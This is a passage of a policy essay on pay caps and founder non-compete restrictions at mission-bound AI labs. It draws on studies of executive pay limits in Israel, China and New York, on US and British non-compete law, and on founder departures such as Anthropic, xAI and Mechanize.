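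So the idea supports paying somewhat less than the market, but a cap well below the market could drive away the people it was supposed to select. Carmela Coyle, the hospital association's president, opposed the healthcare cap, saying it would make it difficult or impossible to recruit "thoughtful, mission-driven leaders". Handy and Katz would expect those leaders to be the last to leave. Both can be right, depending on how far the cap is below market pay, and only experience with real caps can show which effect is stronger.

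A lab that believes Handy and Katz can also lower its pay without a law. A legal cap would prevent the board from abandoning the policy the first time a rival made its chief executive a better offer, but it would also prevent the board from correcting a level it had set badly.

A cap on executive pay would also not cover most of the people who own shares in a lab, including staff like those who pressed OpenAI's board to bring back Altman. Extending the cap to every employee would cover these staff, but it would make researchers far harder to hire.

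### Sam Altman's small salary

Altman's pay would fall below almost any cap. He received $76,001 from OpenAI in 2023 and $73,546 in 2022, according to a tax filing that Bloomberg (2024) reported, and has described his pay as "whatever the minimum for health insurance is". He also has no direct equity in the company.

Altman is nevertheless a billionaire, mostly because of other investments. A document shown at the *Musk v. Altman* trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Those holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant and signed an agreement in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy.

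If a larger deal with OpenAI raised Helion's value by 10%, Altman would gain $170 million, more than 2,000 times his 2023 pay. He testified that he had recused himself from the 2024 agreement on both sides. Recusal would keep him out of the decision but would not stop him from profiting from it. A pay cap would not stop that either, because the money would not come from OpenAI. Preventing it would require a rule about outside businesses.

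Altman's case is also a problem for Handy and Katz's argument. A low salary is a sign of commitment when the person gives something up to accept it. Someone who is already very rich gives up little by working for $76,001, and donors cannot tell from the salary whether the attraction is the mission, the power or the business connections. Altman's pay is therefore poor evidence either way of whether he cares about the mission.

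### Greg Brockman's shares

Brockman's fortune does come from OpenAI. He holds a stake worth nearly $30 billion and testified that he had not personally invested any money in the organisation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He helped found OpenAI as a charity, which could never have given him shares, and became one of the richest people in the world through its for-profit subsidiary.

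Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he had not donated most of this to the nonprofit, and questioned him about a 2017 journal entry: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth two years before the for-profit subsidiary existed, but not that this changed any decision he made about safety or the mission.

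A stake this large creates the kind of incentive that Glaeser and Shleifer describe. Brockman owned about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. If a release like the one in the virus example raised the company's value by $2 billion, he would gain about $70 million, while a nonprofit manager on a flat salary would gain nothing.

Neither a cap on salary nor a cap on pay from the charity alone would have covered Brockman's stake. Even the broad healthcare definition, which counts stock awards, might have covered very little of it. Suppose a founder receives shares worth $400,000 a year for five years, and the shares later become worth 500 times as much. If the law counts the shares at their value on the day the founder receives them, the founder never exceeds a $450,000 cap and ends up with $1 billion.

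Lawmakers could count the later increase in the shares' value as pay, but that would limit what shareholders may earn from their shares. OpenAI's capped-profit structure of 2019 set such a limit by contract. It addressed the problem of founders' shares better than a pay cap would have, although its ceiling still allowed enormous fortunes. A simpler rule for a new lab would forbid the charity's board members from owning shares in its subsidiary. Applying such a rule to shares that people already own would be much harder.

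### Founders of a PBC

A pay cap might do little at a PBC such as Anthropic. Each of its seven founders holds about 240 million shares, worth around $14 billion in October 2026, before the company went public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Dario Amodei would need almost 800 years at his 2025 pay to earn that much. A strict cap would hardly affect him, but it could make hiring an outsider to replace him very difficult, since the outsider would have the capped pay and no founder's stake.

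According to Fortune (2026), the founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and in 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by rich people to donate most of their wealth. These promises could do much good, but they do not remove the incentive to increase a lab's value, because a person who plans to give away a fortune still has a reason to want a bigger one.

A cap would work best for the people who judge safety on a charity's behalf, such as the members of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The charity could pay them a flat fee and forbid them to own shares in the company, so they would have no financial reason to approve a release. There are only a few of them, and most of the job is asking hard questions, so a lab could do this without offering very high pay.

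## What pay caps have done where they were tried

The $450,000 pay cap for California's healthcare executives never took effect, so it offers no evidence of how a cap works. Israel, China and New York have all capped executives' pay, and economists have measured what followed in Israel and China. They have also studied two milder American rules, a tax on high nonprofit pay and a ban on executives helping to decide their own pay.

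### Israel's limit on pay in finance

In spring 2016, Israel's parliament limited executives' pay at banks, insurers and asset managers to 35 times the pay of the firm's lowest-paid worker, including workers employed through contractors. The limit covered salary, bonuses, shares and most benefits, but not pension contributions. Because many bank workers earned the minimum wage, the limit came to about 2.5 million shekels ($660,000) a year. The highest-paid executives at the affected firms had averaged 4.8 million shekels, roughly twice the limit.

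Many people expected Israeli bankers to leave over the pay limits. The Forward's *Will Pay Limits for Israeli Bankers Spark Mass Exodus?* reported fears that the best minds in finance would move to industries without pay limits. Karnit Flug, the governor of Israel's central bank, said she hoped key people would not all retire at once.

Investors were less worried by the limit. Because a parliamentary committee had added it at the last minute, Abudy, Amiram and colleagues (2020), in *Do Executive Compensation Contracts Maximize Firm Value?*, could measure how share prices responded to the surprise. Over three days, the affected firms' shares rose 1.82% more than the market's movements would predict. The rise was concentrated in firms that had been paying more than the binding limit, and it roughly equalled the value of the pay they would save. Investors apparently expected these firms to keep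 the money without losing much talent. Shares also rose more at firms with fewer independent directors, which suggests that weak boards had been overpaying executives.

Graham Rozen (2024), in *Effectiveness of Executive Compensation Cap Law*, followed 36 Israeli financial firms from 2013 to 2019. The pay cap law affected 17 of them, where at least two executives had earned more than 2.5 million shekels. After the law, the affected executives' pay fell by 27%, while other executives' pay rose by 5%. The affected firms did no worse on the stock market. Their return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' stake) fell, but not at firms that kept the same chief executive, so losing experienced leaders may have done some harm.

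The two studies have conflicting findings on departures. Abudy and colleagues found 84 executive departures before the law and only 35 in an equally long period after it. Graham Rozen found that resignations by managers and directors at the affected firms rose from 48 to 56, and from 15 to 27 among each firm's five best-paid people. Abudy and colleagues counted every departure that firms had reported in an immediate filing, whereas Graham Rozen counted only people who quit. The studies also covered different firms and periods. Resignations are the better measure of whether a cap drives people out. By that measure Israel's cap did, though not in large numbers, since there were only 12 more resignations among the top earners of 17 firms in just over three years.

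Israeli executives may have stayed partly because pay fell elsewhere too. Graham Rozen (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Executive Compensation Restriction*, found that companies outside the law also cut the pay of chief executives and chairs who had earned more than 2.5 million shekels. That figure had become a public benchmark, and executives often moved between companies covered by the law and those outside it. The earlier comparison is therefore less reliable, because the law affected the comparison firms too. Bankers who wanted to escape the cap had fewer well-paid jobs to move to.

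The cap also made pay flatter. Fixed pay rose from 62% of the affected executives' total in 2013 to 83% in 2019, although most of the change came before the law took effect. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, flatter pay should make managers less inclined to cut corners for profit. Graham Rozen found no significant change in any of three measures of the firms' risk. Financial risk differs from product safety, but this is disappointing for anyone who expects a pay cap to make executives more careful.

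Hanan Friedman, the chief executive of Bank Leumi, later called the law "bad and harmful" and said it was already difficult to recruit specialists. According to CTech's *Leumi CEO attacks executive pay law as "bad and harmful"*, he said that many banks had moved their technology work into subsidiaries because it was impossible to limit salaries there. The law limits Friedman's own pay, so he has a personal interest in opposing it. But his complaint is the closest parallel in the Israeli evidence to an AI lab's problem, because it concerns technical staff whom uncapped companies also want to hire.

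Israel's government has accepted that the cap can discourage firms from taking a regulated form. A draft law published for comment in 2025 would exempt new small banks from it for ten years after getting a licence. S. Horowitz's *Memorandum of Law to Promote Competition in the Banking Sector* explains that a finance company would otherwise have to cut its executives' pay when it became a bank, which might make them unwilling to lead the change. A cap that applied only to nonprofits and PBCs would give AI founders a similar reason to choose an ordinary company.

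### China's limit on pay in state-owned companies

In September 2009, China's central government capped executive pay at the companies it controlled. An executive's basic salary could be at most five times the average employee's pay, or 7.5 times with an adjustment for the type of firm, and the bonus could be up to three times the salary. In theory an executive could earn 30 times the average, but officials had to approve the adjustment and the bonus, and the actual ratio stayed far lower, at about 12 in 2014.

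Bae, Gong and Tong (2023), in *Restricting CEO pay backfires*, compared 102 of the capped companies with 1,212 others between 2005 and 2015. Chief executives' pay at the capped companies fell by 17.7% relative to the others. Most of this gap seems to have come from missed raises. Median pay at the capped companies was about the same in 2015 as in 2010, while at private companies it grew by a third.

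Relative to the other companies, spending on travel, entertainment, cars, meetings and similar items rose by 23% per executive, and operating profit as a share of sales fell by 3.85 percentage points. This profit measure fell most where the pay cuts were largest. Pay also became less closely linked to performance. Bae and colleagues conclude that executives replaced lost pay with perks and had less reason to work hard.

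The evidence on perks is weaker than that on pay. Only 57 of the 102 companies disclosed the relevant expenses, and some of the spending was surely ordinary business travel. The increase also reversed quickly after President Xi Jinping began an anticorruption campaign in late 2012, and by 2015 median spending per executive was lower than before the cap. Governments can apparently control perks if they police them as well as pay, but few would want to run a campaign like Xi's to enforce a salary rule.

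Bae and colleagues point out that the Israeli share-price study covered about 20 financial firms and mostly measured investors' immediate reaction, whereas theirs followed many industries for years. Graham Rozen's longer study reduces that difference in method, but the results still disagree. A more likely explanation is that Israeli executives' pay could be cut further without harming their firms. They earned well over $1 million a year on average, and some of that seems to have come from compliant boards. The average chief executive of a capped Chinese company earned about $95,000, which was low for the size of the business. Israel's limit also covered most benefits, so its executives had fewer ways to make up for lost pay.

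For an AI lab, it matters whether high pay comes from a weak board or from competition. A chief executive who helped choose the directors may well be overpaid. A researcher whose salary matches another company's offer is much less likely to be overpaid, because the researcher has no influence over the board.

### New York's Executive Order 38

New York tried a dollar limit on nonprofit pay. Under an executive order that Governor Andrew Cuomo signed in January 2012, the state's health department limited executives' pay to $199,000 at organisations that depended on state money. A "hard cap" limited how much state money could go towards an executive's pay, and a "soft cap" limited pay from all sources, including private donations (Barclay Damon, *Court of Appeals Strikes Down "Soft" $199,000 Executive-Compensation Cap*, 2018; PKF O'Connor Davies, *New York State Governor Rescinds Executive Order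 38*, 2022).

Care providers sued, and in October 2018 the state's highest court upheld the hard cap but struck down the soft one by four votes to three, according to Garfunkel Wild's *Court of Appeals Affirms Lower Court's Decision Striking Down "Soft Cap"* (2018). The legislature had told the department to buy good, affordable care with state funds. The judges held that the department had added its own goal of "limiting executive compensation as a matter of public policy", as quoted by New York Appellate Digest (2018). After the ruling, an organisation with enough income from other sources could pay its executives any amount.

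Cuomo's successor, Kathy Hochul, did not renew the order in October 2021, and the department repealed its rules the following year. Providers no longer have to disclose their executives' pay under the order, according to LeadingAge New York's *DOH Repeals EO-38 Limits on Administrative Expenses and Executive Compensation*. The case gives no good evidence about whether executives left or care improved, but it shows that a cap on all pay needs clear authority from the legislature or the voters. An attorney general who tried to impose such a cap on every AI charity by regulation could face the same objection.

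### Taxes and rules about who sets pay

Balsam and Hall, in *The Impact of Section 4960 Excise Tax on Nonprofit Executive Compensation*, found that employees covered by the federal tax on nonprofit pay above $1 million became more likely to have their pay cut. The researchers also found that new chief executives took steeper cuts than those who stayed, and that more chief executives left. Balsam and Hall think some of those who left had disagreed with their boards over who should bear the cost of the tax.

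Wilson (2025), in *The Fallacies Behind The Excise Tax*, argues that Congress was wrong to expect nonprofits to respond to the tax the way companies respond to losing a tax deduction. The tax now covers researchers as well as executives, so a nonprofit lab that paid a researcher $10 million would owe $1.89 million in excise tax that a rival company would not.

New York also changed who sets pay. From July 2014, a state law barred nonprofit executives from attending or taking part in their boards' discussions of their own pay. Babenko, Bennett and Sen (2021), in *Regulating CEO Pay*, studied 14,765 nonprofits across the country and found that the law lowered chief executives' pay by 2–3%, and by more than 5% at nonprofits that earned much of their income commercially. Donations and volunteering rose, and chief executives did not leave in unusual numbers or report working fewer hours.

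The law also made other changes, such as requiring whistleblower policies, which might explain some of the extra donations. The evidence that it affected pay is stronger, because pay did not change for other executives at the same nonprofits, who were less likely to have been present when pay was set. Babenko and colleagues cite two studies that found California's requirement that nonprofit pay be "just and reasonable" had instead raised chief executives' pay.

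### What AI labs have had to pay

OpenAI paid large salaries even when it was only a charity. The New York Times reported in 2018, citing the organisation's tax filing, that OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. It paid Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher, more than $800,000 that year, although he joined only in March. A $450,000 cap on all staff would have ruled out both packages in OpenAI's first full year.

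Offers have since grown much larger. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. That is far more than Amodei's $18 million package. Few people get such offers, but the Wall Street Journal reported later that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A $450,000 cap that counted shares would therefore affect much of the workforce.

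Suppose a lab with a $450,000 cap wants to hire a researcher who has an offer of $2 million a year from an ordinary company. If the jobs are otherwise alike, the researcher will join the lab only if working for the mission is worth at least $1.55 million a year to them. Over four years, they would give up $6.2 million. The table gives the same calculation for other offers, ignoring taxes.

| Best other offer, per year | What the mission must be worth, per year | Share of the offer given up |
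|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | $450,000 | 50% |
| $2 million | $1.55 million | 78% |
| $18 million, like Amodei's 2025 package | $17.55 million | 97.5% |
| $62.5 million, like Deitke's average at Meta | $62.05 million | 99.3% |

Israel's cap was comparable to the top row because it took away a little under half of the highest-paid executives' income. Bankers could not avoid the limit by joining another Israeli bank, but a capped AI lab would have to compete with uncapped companies such as Google and Meta. The Israeli evidence therefore cannot show that a lab would keep its staff under a $450,000 cap.

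### People who take less for the mission

Some researchers accept much less than they could earn elsewhere. Sutskever told the New York Times that he had turned down offers worth multiple times his OpenAI pay, and that others had done the same. If "multiple" means at least two, he gave up at least half of his best offer, and probably more than $1.9 million a year. This strongly supports the idea that a mission can attract committed people for less pay.

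But he was still earning $1.9 million. If he had an offer of twice that, staying under a $450,000 cap would have meant giving up 88% of it instead of 50%. He might have agreed, since an extra million matters less to someone who is already comfortable. However, a lab needs hundreds of skilled people, and not all of them will be that committed or comfortable.

More recent examples are harder to interpret. Amodei said in 2025 that many Anthropic employees had refused offers from Meta. Those employees owned shares in a fast-growing company, so staying was not necessarily a financial sacrifice, though they may well have cared about Anthropic's mission too. OpenAI began offering its staff a share of profits in 2019, which suggests that its leaders did not expect salaries and idealism alone to attract enough people.

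### Capping executives but not researchers

Capping pay for only the chief executive and a few other officers would avoid most of this problem. A lab might need to fill five such jobs, and it could look for candidates who are already rich or unusually committed. Altman's small salary suggests that this can work, at least with a chief executive who is already rich.

If a cap covered executives but not researchers, a head of research earning $5 million might refuse to become chief executive for $450,000. A milder version of this problem arose in Israel, where Graham Rozen found that chief executives' pay fell by 11% at the affected firms while their deputies' pay rose by 7%. Rozen asked how this would affect the deputies' ambition. A lab could also avoid the cap by calling its most powerful manager a "senior researcher", so the rule would need to cover anyone who can approve a model's release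 or direct a large part of the budget, whatever their title.

### Alternatives to a fixed cap

The mildest alternative is to copy New York's ban on executives discussing their own pay. It is unlikely to drive anyone away, but it would barely change an executive's incentives, because a 3% cut would reduce an $18 million package to about $17.5 million.

A limit on bonuses would fit the safety argument better because it leaves a lab free to offer a high flat salary. The European Union limited bankers' bonuses relative to their salaries in 2013. According to research that Graham Rozen summarises, banks raised fixed pay enough to keep their executives from leaving. The banks' risk-adjusted performance still got worse, so flat pay did not reliably make banks prudent. For an AI lab, the limit would also have to cover share awards, which many researchers want most.

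Deferred pay lets people earn a lot but makes them wait. British rules introduced after the financial crisis led banks to defer more of their bonuses and take less risk, according to another study in Graham Rozen's review, though British banks also lost more chief executives than comparable American ones. A lab could hold back half of an executive's bonus for three years and cancel it if an investigation found they had skipped a required safety test. Delay alone would achieve less, because an executive who has to keep shares for three years still gains from anything that raises their value, including a rushed release that happens to go well.

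Labs could also tie pay to safety duties, such as finishing tests before a release or fixing the faults that outside assessors find. But managers might choose easy targets or concentrate on whatever earned the bonus. Israel's central bank raised a related concern when Bank Leumi wanted to link part of Friedman's pay to the value of its investment arm. The central bank said that tying a senior manager's pay to one business activity could distort the manager's judgement, and Bank Leumi dropped the plan. The same objection applies more strongly to bonuses for releasing a model on time, and a lab could ban those.

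If a lab pays executives for safety work, people outside management should set the targets and decide whether they have been met. At OpenAI, the obvious body to do this would be the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

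## Restricting founders from competing with their former work

A pay cap gives a lab's founder one more reason to leave and start a company that has no cap. A founder restriction could block that route, but the phrase covers rules against three quite different acts:

- A founder leaves the lab and starts a rival. The usual legal tool against this is a non-compete clause, in which someone promises not to join or start a competing business for a set time after leaving.
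- A founder who still works at the lab makes money from a competing business. The duty of loyalty deals with this. It requires directors and senior managers to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own.
- A nonprofit's leaders move its technology or staff into a company. Charity law deals with this by protecting the nonprofit's assets.

The law already gives a lab, or the attorney general, a fair amount of power over founders who still hold their positions and over what happens to a charity's property. Stopping founders from competing after they leave is much harder, especially in California.

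### Founders who are still in post

Directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty whether they run a charity, a PBC or an ordinary company. In 1939 the Delaware Supreme Court enforced that duty against Charles Guth, the president of Loft, which ran candy stores and soda fountains. Guth had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business after it went bankrupt and built it up with Loft's money and staff. The court made him hand his Pepsi shares to Loft because he had taken an opportunity that belonged to the company. A founder who used a lab's chips and researchers to build a private AI start-up would be in much the same position.

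The duty allows some outside interests. A founder can usually keep a stake in another business after disclosing it, as long as directors with nothing to gain approve any deals between that business and the lab. Delaware also lets a company give up its claim to certain business opportunities in advance, so a founder with enough bargaining power could get permission to pursue them. Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI show how much these rules allow. A stricter rule could forbid founders, while they work at a lab, to own shares in its competitors or large suppliers. A lab could probably impose this by contract even in California, where the law mainly targets restrictions that apply after a person leaves.

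The duty of loyalty also limits how a founder may prepare to leave. In 1966 the California Supreme Court ruled against the president of a law-book publisher who had secretly helped a rival recruit the publisher's staff. He could plan his own move to the rival, but he could not help it hire his colleagues while he was still in charge of them.

### Moving a charity's work into a company

A charity owns its code, patents, trained models and name, and its directors can sell or license these to a company only for fair value. But its employees can resign and join the company within days. This gap is serious in AI, where much of a lab's value is in what its researchers know. An independent appraiser could at least price unpublished results and half-finished models, and the duty of loyalty should stop directors from profiting personally by steering staff into a company.

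### Why California makes non-competes so difficult

California voids any contract that stops a person from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions, and courts must read the ban broadly (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600*). Since January 2024, employers have had to tell current and former staff about any void clause in their contracts, according to *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition* (Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell, 2024).

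Writing the contract in another state rarely helps. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) describes a 1998 case in which a California court refused to enforce a Maryland non-compete against a worker who had left a Maryland company for a job in California.

The main exception is for people who sell a business. According to SHRM, an association for human resources managers, they can generally agree not to compete with the buyer in the area where the business operated. This is of little use to a charity, because its founder has no shares to sell. It works better for founders who have made a fortune from their lab, such as Brockman, who could sign such a promise if he sold his entire stake in OpenAI.

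California's legislature or voters could create another exception for charity founders. They would have to explain why someone who gave up the chance to own equity should have less freedom afterwards than someone who started an ordinary company.

In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to go further than California by publishing a rule that would have banned new non-competes nationwide. Existing clauses would have stayed in force only for senior executives. A Texas court struck the rule down before it took effect because it found that the FTC had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily. The FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals in September 2025 and formally removed the rule on 12 February 2026, according to its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026).

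States therefore still decide whether to enforce non-competes. The federal rule would have made new non-competes for founders illegal at PBCs in every state, though probably not at most charities, because the FTC's powers mainly cover businesses run for profit. A lab in a state that enforces non-competes can still use them. OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to move to such a state and persuade their staff to come.

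### Paid leave in Britain

English courts have disliked non-competes since at least 1414, when a judge threatened an employer with jail for trying to stop a dyer from working in the same town. Today they enforce a clause only if the employer shows that it is reasonable. About five million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, which typically lasts around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Courts would probably enforce one longer than 12 months only in exceptional cases.

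The department asked for views on banning the clauses, limiting their length, or banning them only for people below a certain salary. The CMA (2026), Britain's competition authority, favoured a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else. The consultation closed in February 2026, and the government does not seem to have announced a decision. Under the CMA's plan, a lab could still restrict a founder for a few months.

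British employers also use "garden leave", in which a departing employee gets full pay during a notice period but may not work for anyone else. This is easier to defend than an unpaid ban because the employer bears much of the cost. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, uses both methods. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that staff on important projects such as the Gemini models often face six-month restrictions, while senior researchers can face a year. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. A former employee complained that a year is "forever in AI", a remark that TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* also quotes.

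These restrictions have not stopped people from leaving. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 that number had fallen to about two. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known research, left after nearly 13 years to found a London start-up now worth $5.1 billion.

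The figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including those in California, where non-competes can't bind them, so they don't show how many people stayed in London because of a non-compete. They do suggest that a lab can keep its staff without such clauses. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, although any company growing that fast would have a high ratio.

Paid leave would be expensive for a charity. Six months of leave for a researcher who earns $2 million a year would cost $1 million, and donors might reasonably question paying someone not to work. But a large lab could easily afford it for a handful of founders and senior managers.

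### What happens when states change the rules

Michigan began enforcing non-competes by accident in 1985, when its legislature repealed a group of old antitrust laws, including one that had banned the clauses since 1905. It seems nobody noticed the ban was gone until lawyers read the new statute. Economists find the change useful because it had nothing to do with how often people in Michigan were already moving between jobs.

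Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, Michigan inventors outside the car industry moved between employers 19.8% less than the trend in the other states would predict. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, which many frontier AI researchers also have.

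That percentage comes from a draft. The journal version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, reached the same conclusions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size. Patent records also omit any job a person held between two inventions. Even if the draft figure is right, about four in five moves still happened.

Some inventors responded by leaving Michigan. In their 2015 study, Marx and colleagues found that moves from Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes became 35% more likely after the change, while such moves became 32% less likely among inventors in the comparison states. The effect was strongest for inventors whose work had the most influence. An engineer who had moved from New York told them that his non-compete "is the only reason I'm working in California today". A state that restricted AI founders could also lose the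 people it was trying to keep.

Hawaii, by contrast, banned non-competes in new contracts from July 2015, but only for technology workers. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared these workers with workers in Hawaii's other industries and with technology workers in other states. The ban raised mobility by 11% and new hires' pay by about 4%. Average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%, as one would expect, since the ban did not cover existing contracts.

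Hawaii is a small and unusual labour market, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also examined 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Technology workers who started a job in a state with average enforcement had earned 4.6% less after eight years than similar workers in a state with no enforcement. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, also found that stronger enforcement lowered pay and mobility, and that some of the harm reached workers across state borders.

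None of this research is about founders of AI labs, but it does show that non-competes keep some people from leaving their jobs. They also weaken the bargaining power of workers who never try to leave, because those workers get fewer outside offers. A nonprofit lab that introduced a non-compete would be asking staff who already have no equity to accept weaker bargaining power too. If the lab also had a pay cap, it could not offer them more money to compensate.

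### Four cases

People who want founder restrictions usually have particular episodes in mind. The table shows how each legal tool would have applied to four of them if California had allowed ordinary non-competes.

| Case | Non-compete | Duty of loyalty | Protection of charitable assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI puts its research into its own for-profit subsidiary, 2019 | No effect, because nobody left | Directors with a personal stake would have to leave the decision to others | Could require fair value, or block the transfer |
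| OpenAI staff found Anthropic, 2021 | Delay of a year or two, if it covered senior staff | Limits on recruiting colleagues before leaving | Only if they took OpenAI's property |
| Musk founds xAI, 2023 | No effect unless it lasted about five years | No effect, because he had left the board | Only if he took OpenAI's property |
| Epoch AI staff found Mechanize, 2025 | Doubtful, because the two do different work | Limits on using Epoch's time for the new business | Only if they took Epoch's property |

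#### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he and several colleagues left in late 2020, after disagreements about the company's direction and its approach to safety. They founded Anthropic the following year. None of Anthropic's seven founders was among those OpenAI had named as its founders in 2015, so a rule that covered only founders would not have applied to any of them. A two-year rule that also covered senior staff would have barred them from competing until shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

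People who think each new lab makes the race more dangerous might welcome that delay. But many supporters of binding missions believe OpenAI was already drifting from its mission, and the rule would have stopped its internal critics from trying to do better. The complaint about donors' money is also weaker in this case, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI by 2020 and charity was no longer paying for most of what these people learned there.

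#### xAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements* reports that non-competes for engineers usually last one or two years, so an ordinary clause would have expired well before he founded xAI. A clause that lasted five years or more would be hard to defend as reasonable, particularly for a donor and unpaid director. It would also discourage anyone with a technology business from joining a charity's board.

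The duty of loyalty is more relevant to what Musk did earlier. In June 2017, while he was on OpenAI's board, Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Whether this was improper depends on what Musk told the other directors and whether they agreed. When he left in February 2018, OpenAI said his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's growing work on AI. If that was why he left, the conflict rules worked as intended. But at the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI's lawyers said he left because the others would not let him control a for-profit version of the lab.

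#### Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests what models can do. In April 2025, co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced that he would leave to start Mechanize, a company that aims to "enable the full automation of the economy", as Fortune reported. Epoch researchers Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil joined him. This angered some people who had supported Epoch out of concern about AI, because its donors had in effect paid to train people who now wanted to speed AI up.

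A non-compete would have been a poor remedy. Epoch publishes research and Mechanize planned to make training material for AI models, so a court might well have decided that they did not compete. The critics objected mainly that Mechanize worked against what they took to be Epoch's purpose. A clause banning this would have to define that purpose, and Epoch's own staff disagreed about whether faster AI progress was good or bad. A forecasting group that hired only people willing to sign such a clause could end up with researchers who all held the same opinion.

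Epoch would also have had to enforce the clause, but it publicly wished the three founders luck. Its largest listed donor, Coefficient Giving, does not seem to have lost confidence in Epoch either. The grantmaker, which spends heavily on AI safety, gave Epoch about $26 million in 2026, most of it in October, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page.

#### OpenAI's own subsidiary

OpenAI's nonprofit set up its own capped-profit company in 2019, so people could turn its research into a business without leaving. A non-compete would not have prevented this, which is the episode campaigners complain about most.

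The duty of loyalty and charity law both apply to the deal. Directors who expected to own part of the new company should have let the other directors set the terms, and an outside valuer could have estimated what the research was worth. The nonprofit might still have approved the same deal, since a large share of future profits can be fair payment for research that earns nothing. But the public would have had a record of what the charity gave up, long before Brockman's stake reached $30 billion. Supporters of binding missions could readily welcome a rule requiring these steps.

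### The case for restricting people who leave

One argument for restricting founders is that they could otherwise profit from research that donors funded. Suppose donors give a charity $50 million, which it spends on training ten researchers and finding out which ideas fail. The ten then leave and start a company that investors value at $1 billion. Even if they took no code or documents, they learned what not to try at the donors' expense, and the charity gets nothing for it. Confidentiality agreements are a weak defence because it is very difficult to tell whether a former employee is using a secret, whereas it is much easier to find out where the person works.

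There is some evidence that employers invest more in their staff when they can keep them. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which average enforcement of non-competes was associated with 14% more training than no enforcement. In Britain, the CMA found only slightly more formal training among workers with non-competes.

The racing argument for these restrictions is that each new lab pressures the others to release models sooner. Non-competes probably reduce the number of new companies. The FTC expected its ban on non-competes to produce 8,500 more new businesses a year, a 2.7% increase, and counted this as a benefit. Someone who wants fewer frontier labs would consider some of those businesses a harm.

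A restriction could also strengthen a nonprofit's board. The OpenAI staff's threat to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft in November 2023 would have been much less convincing if both men had been barred from working for a competitor for a year. Strengthening the board seems a better reason for a founder restriction than the race, because the restriction would help the board use a power it already formally had.

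### The case against

The same rule would also restrict people who leave because they think the lab has become dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, left OpenAI in 2024 and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab whose only stated aim is to build safe AI. He was one of OpenAI's founders, so even the narrowest founder restriction would have applied to him. Researchers may keep quiet and stay if resigning means a year or two out of their field.

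A rule that covered only mission-bound labs would also do little to slow the race. Nolan reports that four senior Google researchers, including its chief scientist Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop. Google is an ordinary company, so the rule would not have covered them, though it would have kept former OpenAI staff out of the field.

Rich companies can also pay to have a restriction lifted. The telecoms company Nortel paid its rival Motorola $11 million to release an executive it wanted to make chief executive, according to Marx and Fleming. That sum would be trivial for Google or Meta but significant for a small safety lab. Marx and Fleming conclude from the wider research that non-competes tend to favour established firms over workers and young firms.

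Founders would consider all this when choosing a legal form. Co-founders often fall out, as OpenAI's did. If a founder sees a one-in-three chance of leaving within five years, starting the lab as a charity would mean the same chance of a long spell out of AI. An ordinary company in California would carry no such risk. People who are confident they will always control the lab would mind the rule least, and they are not obviously the best people to run a charity.

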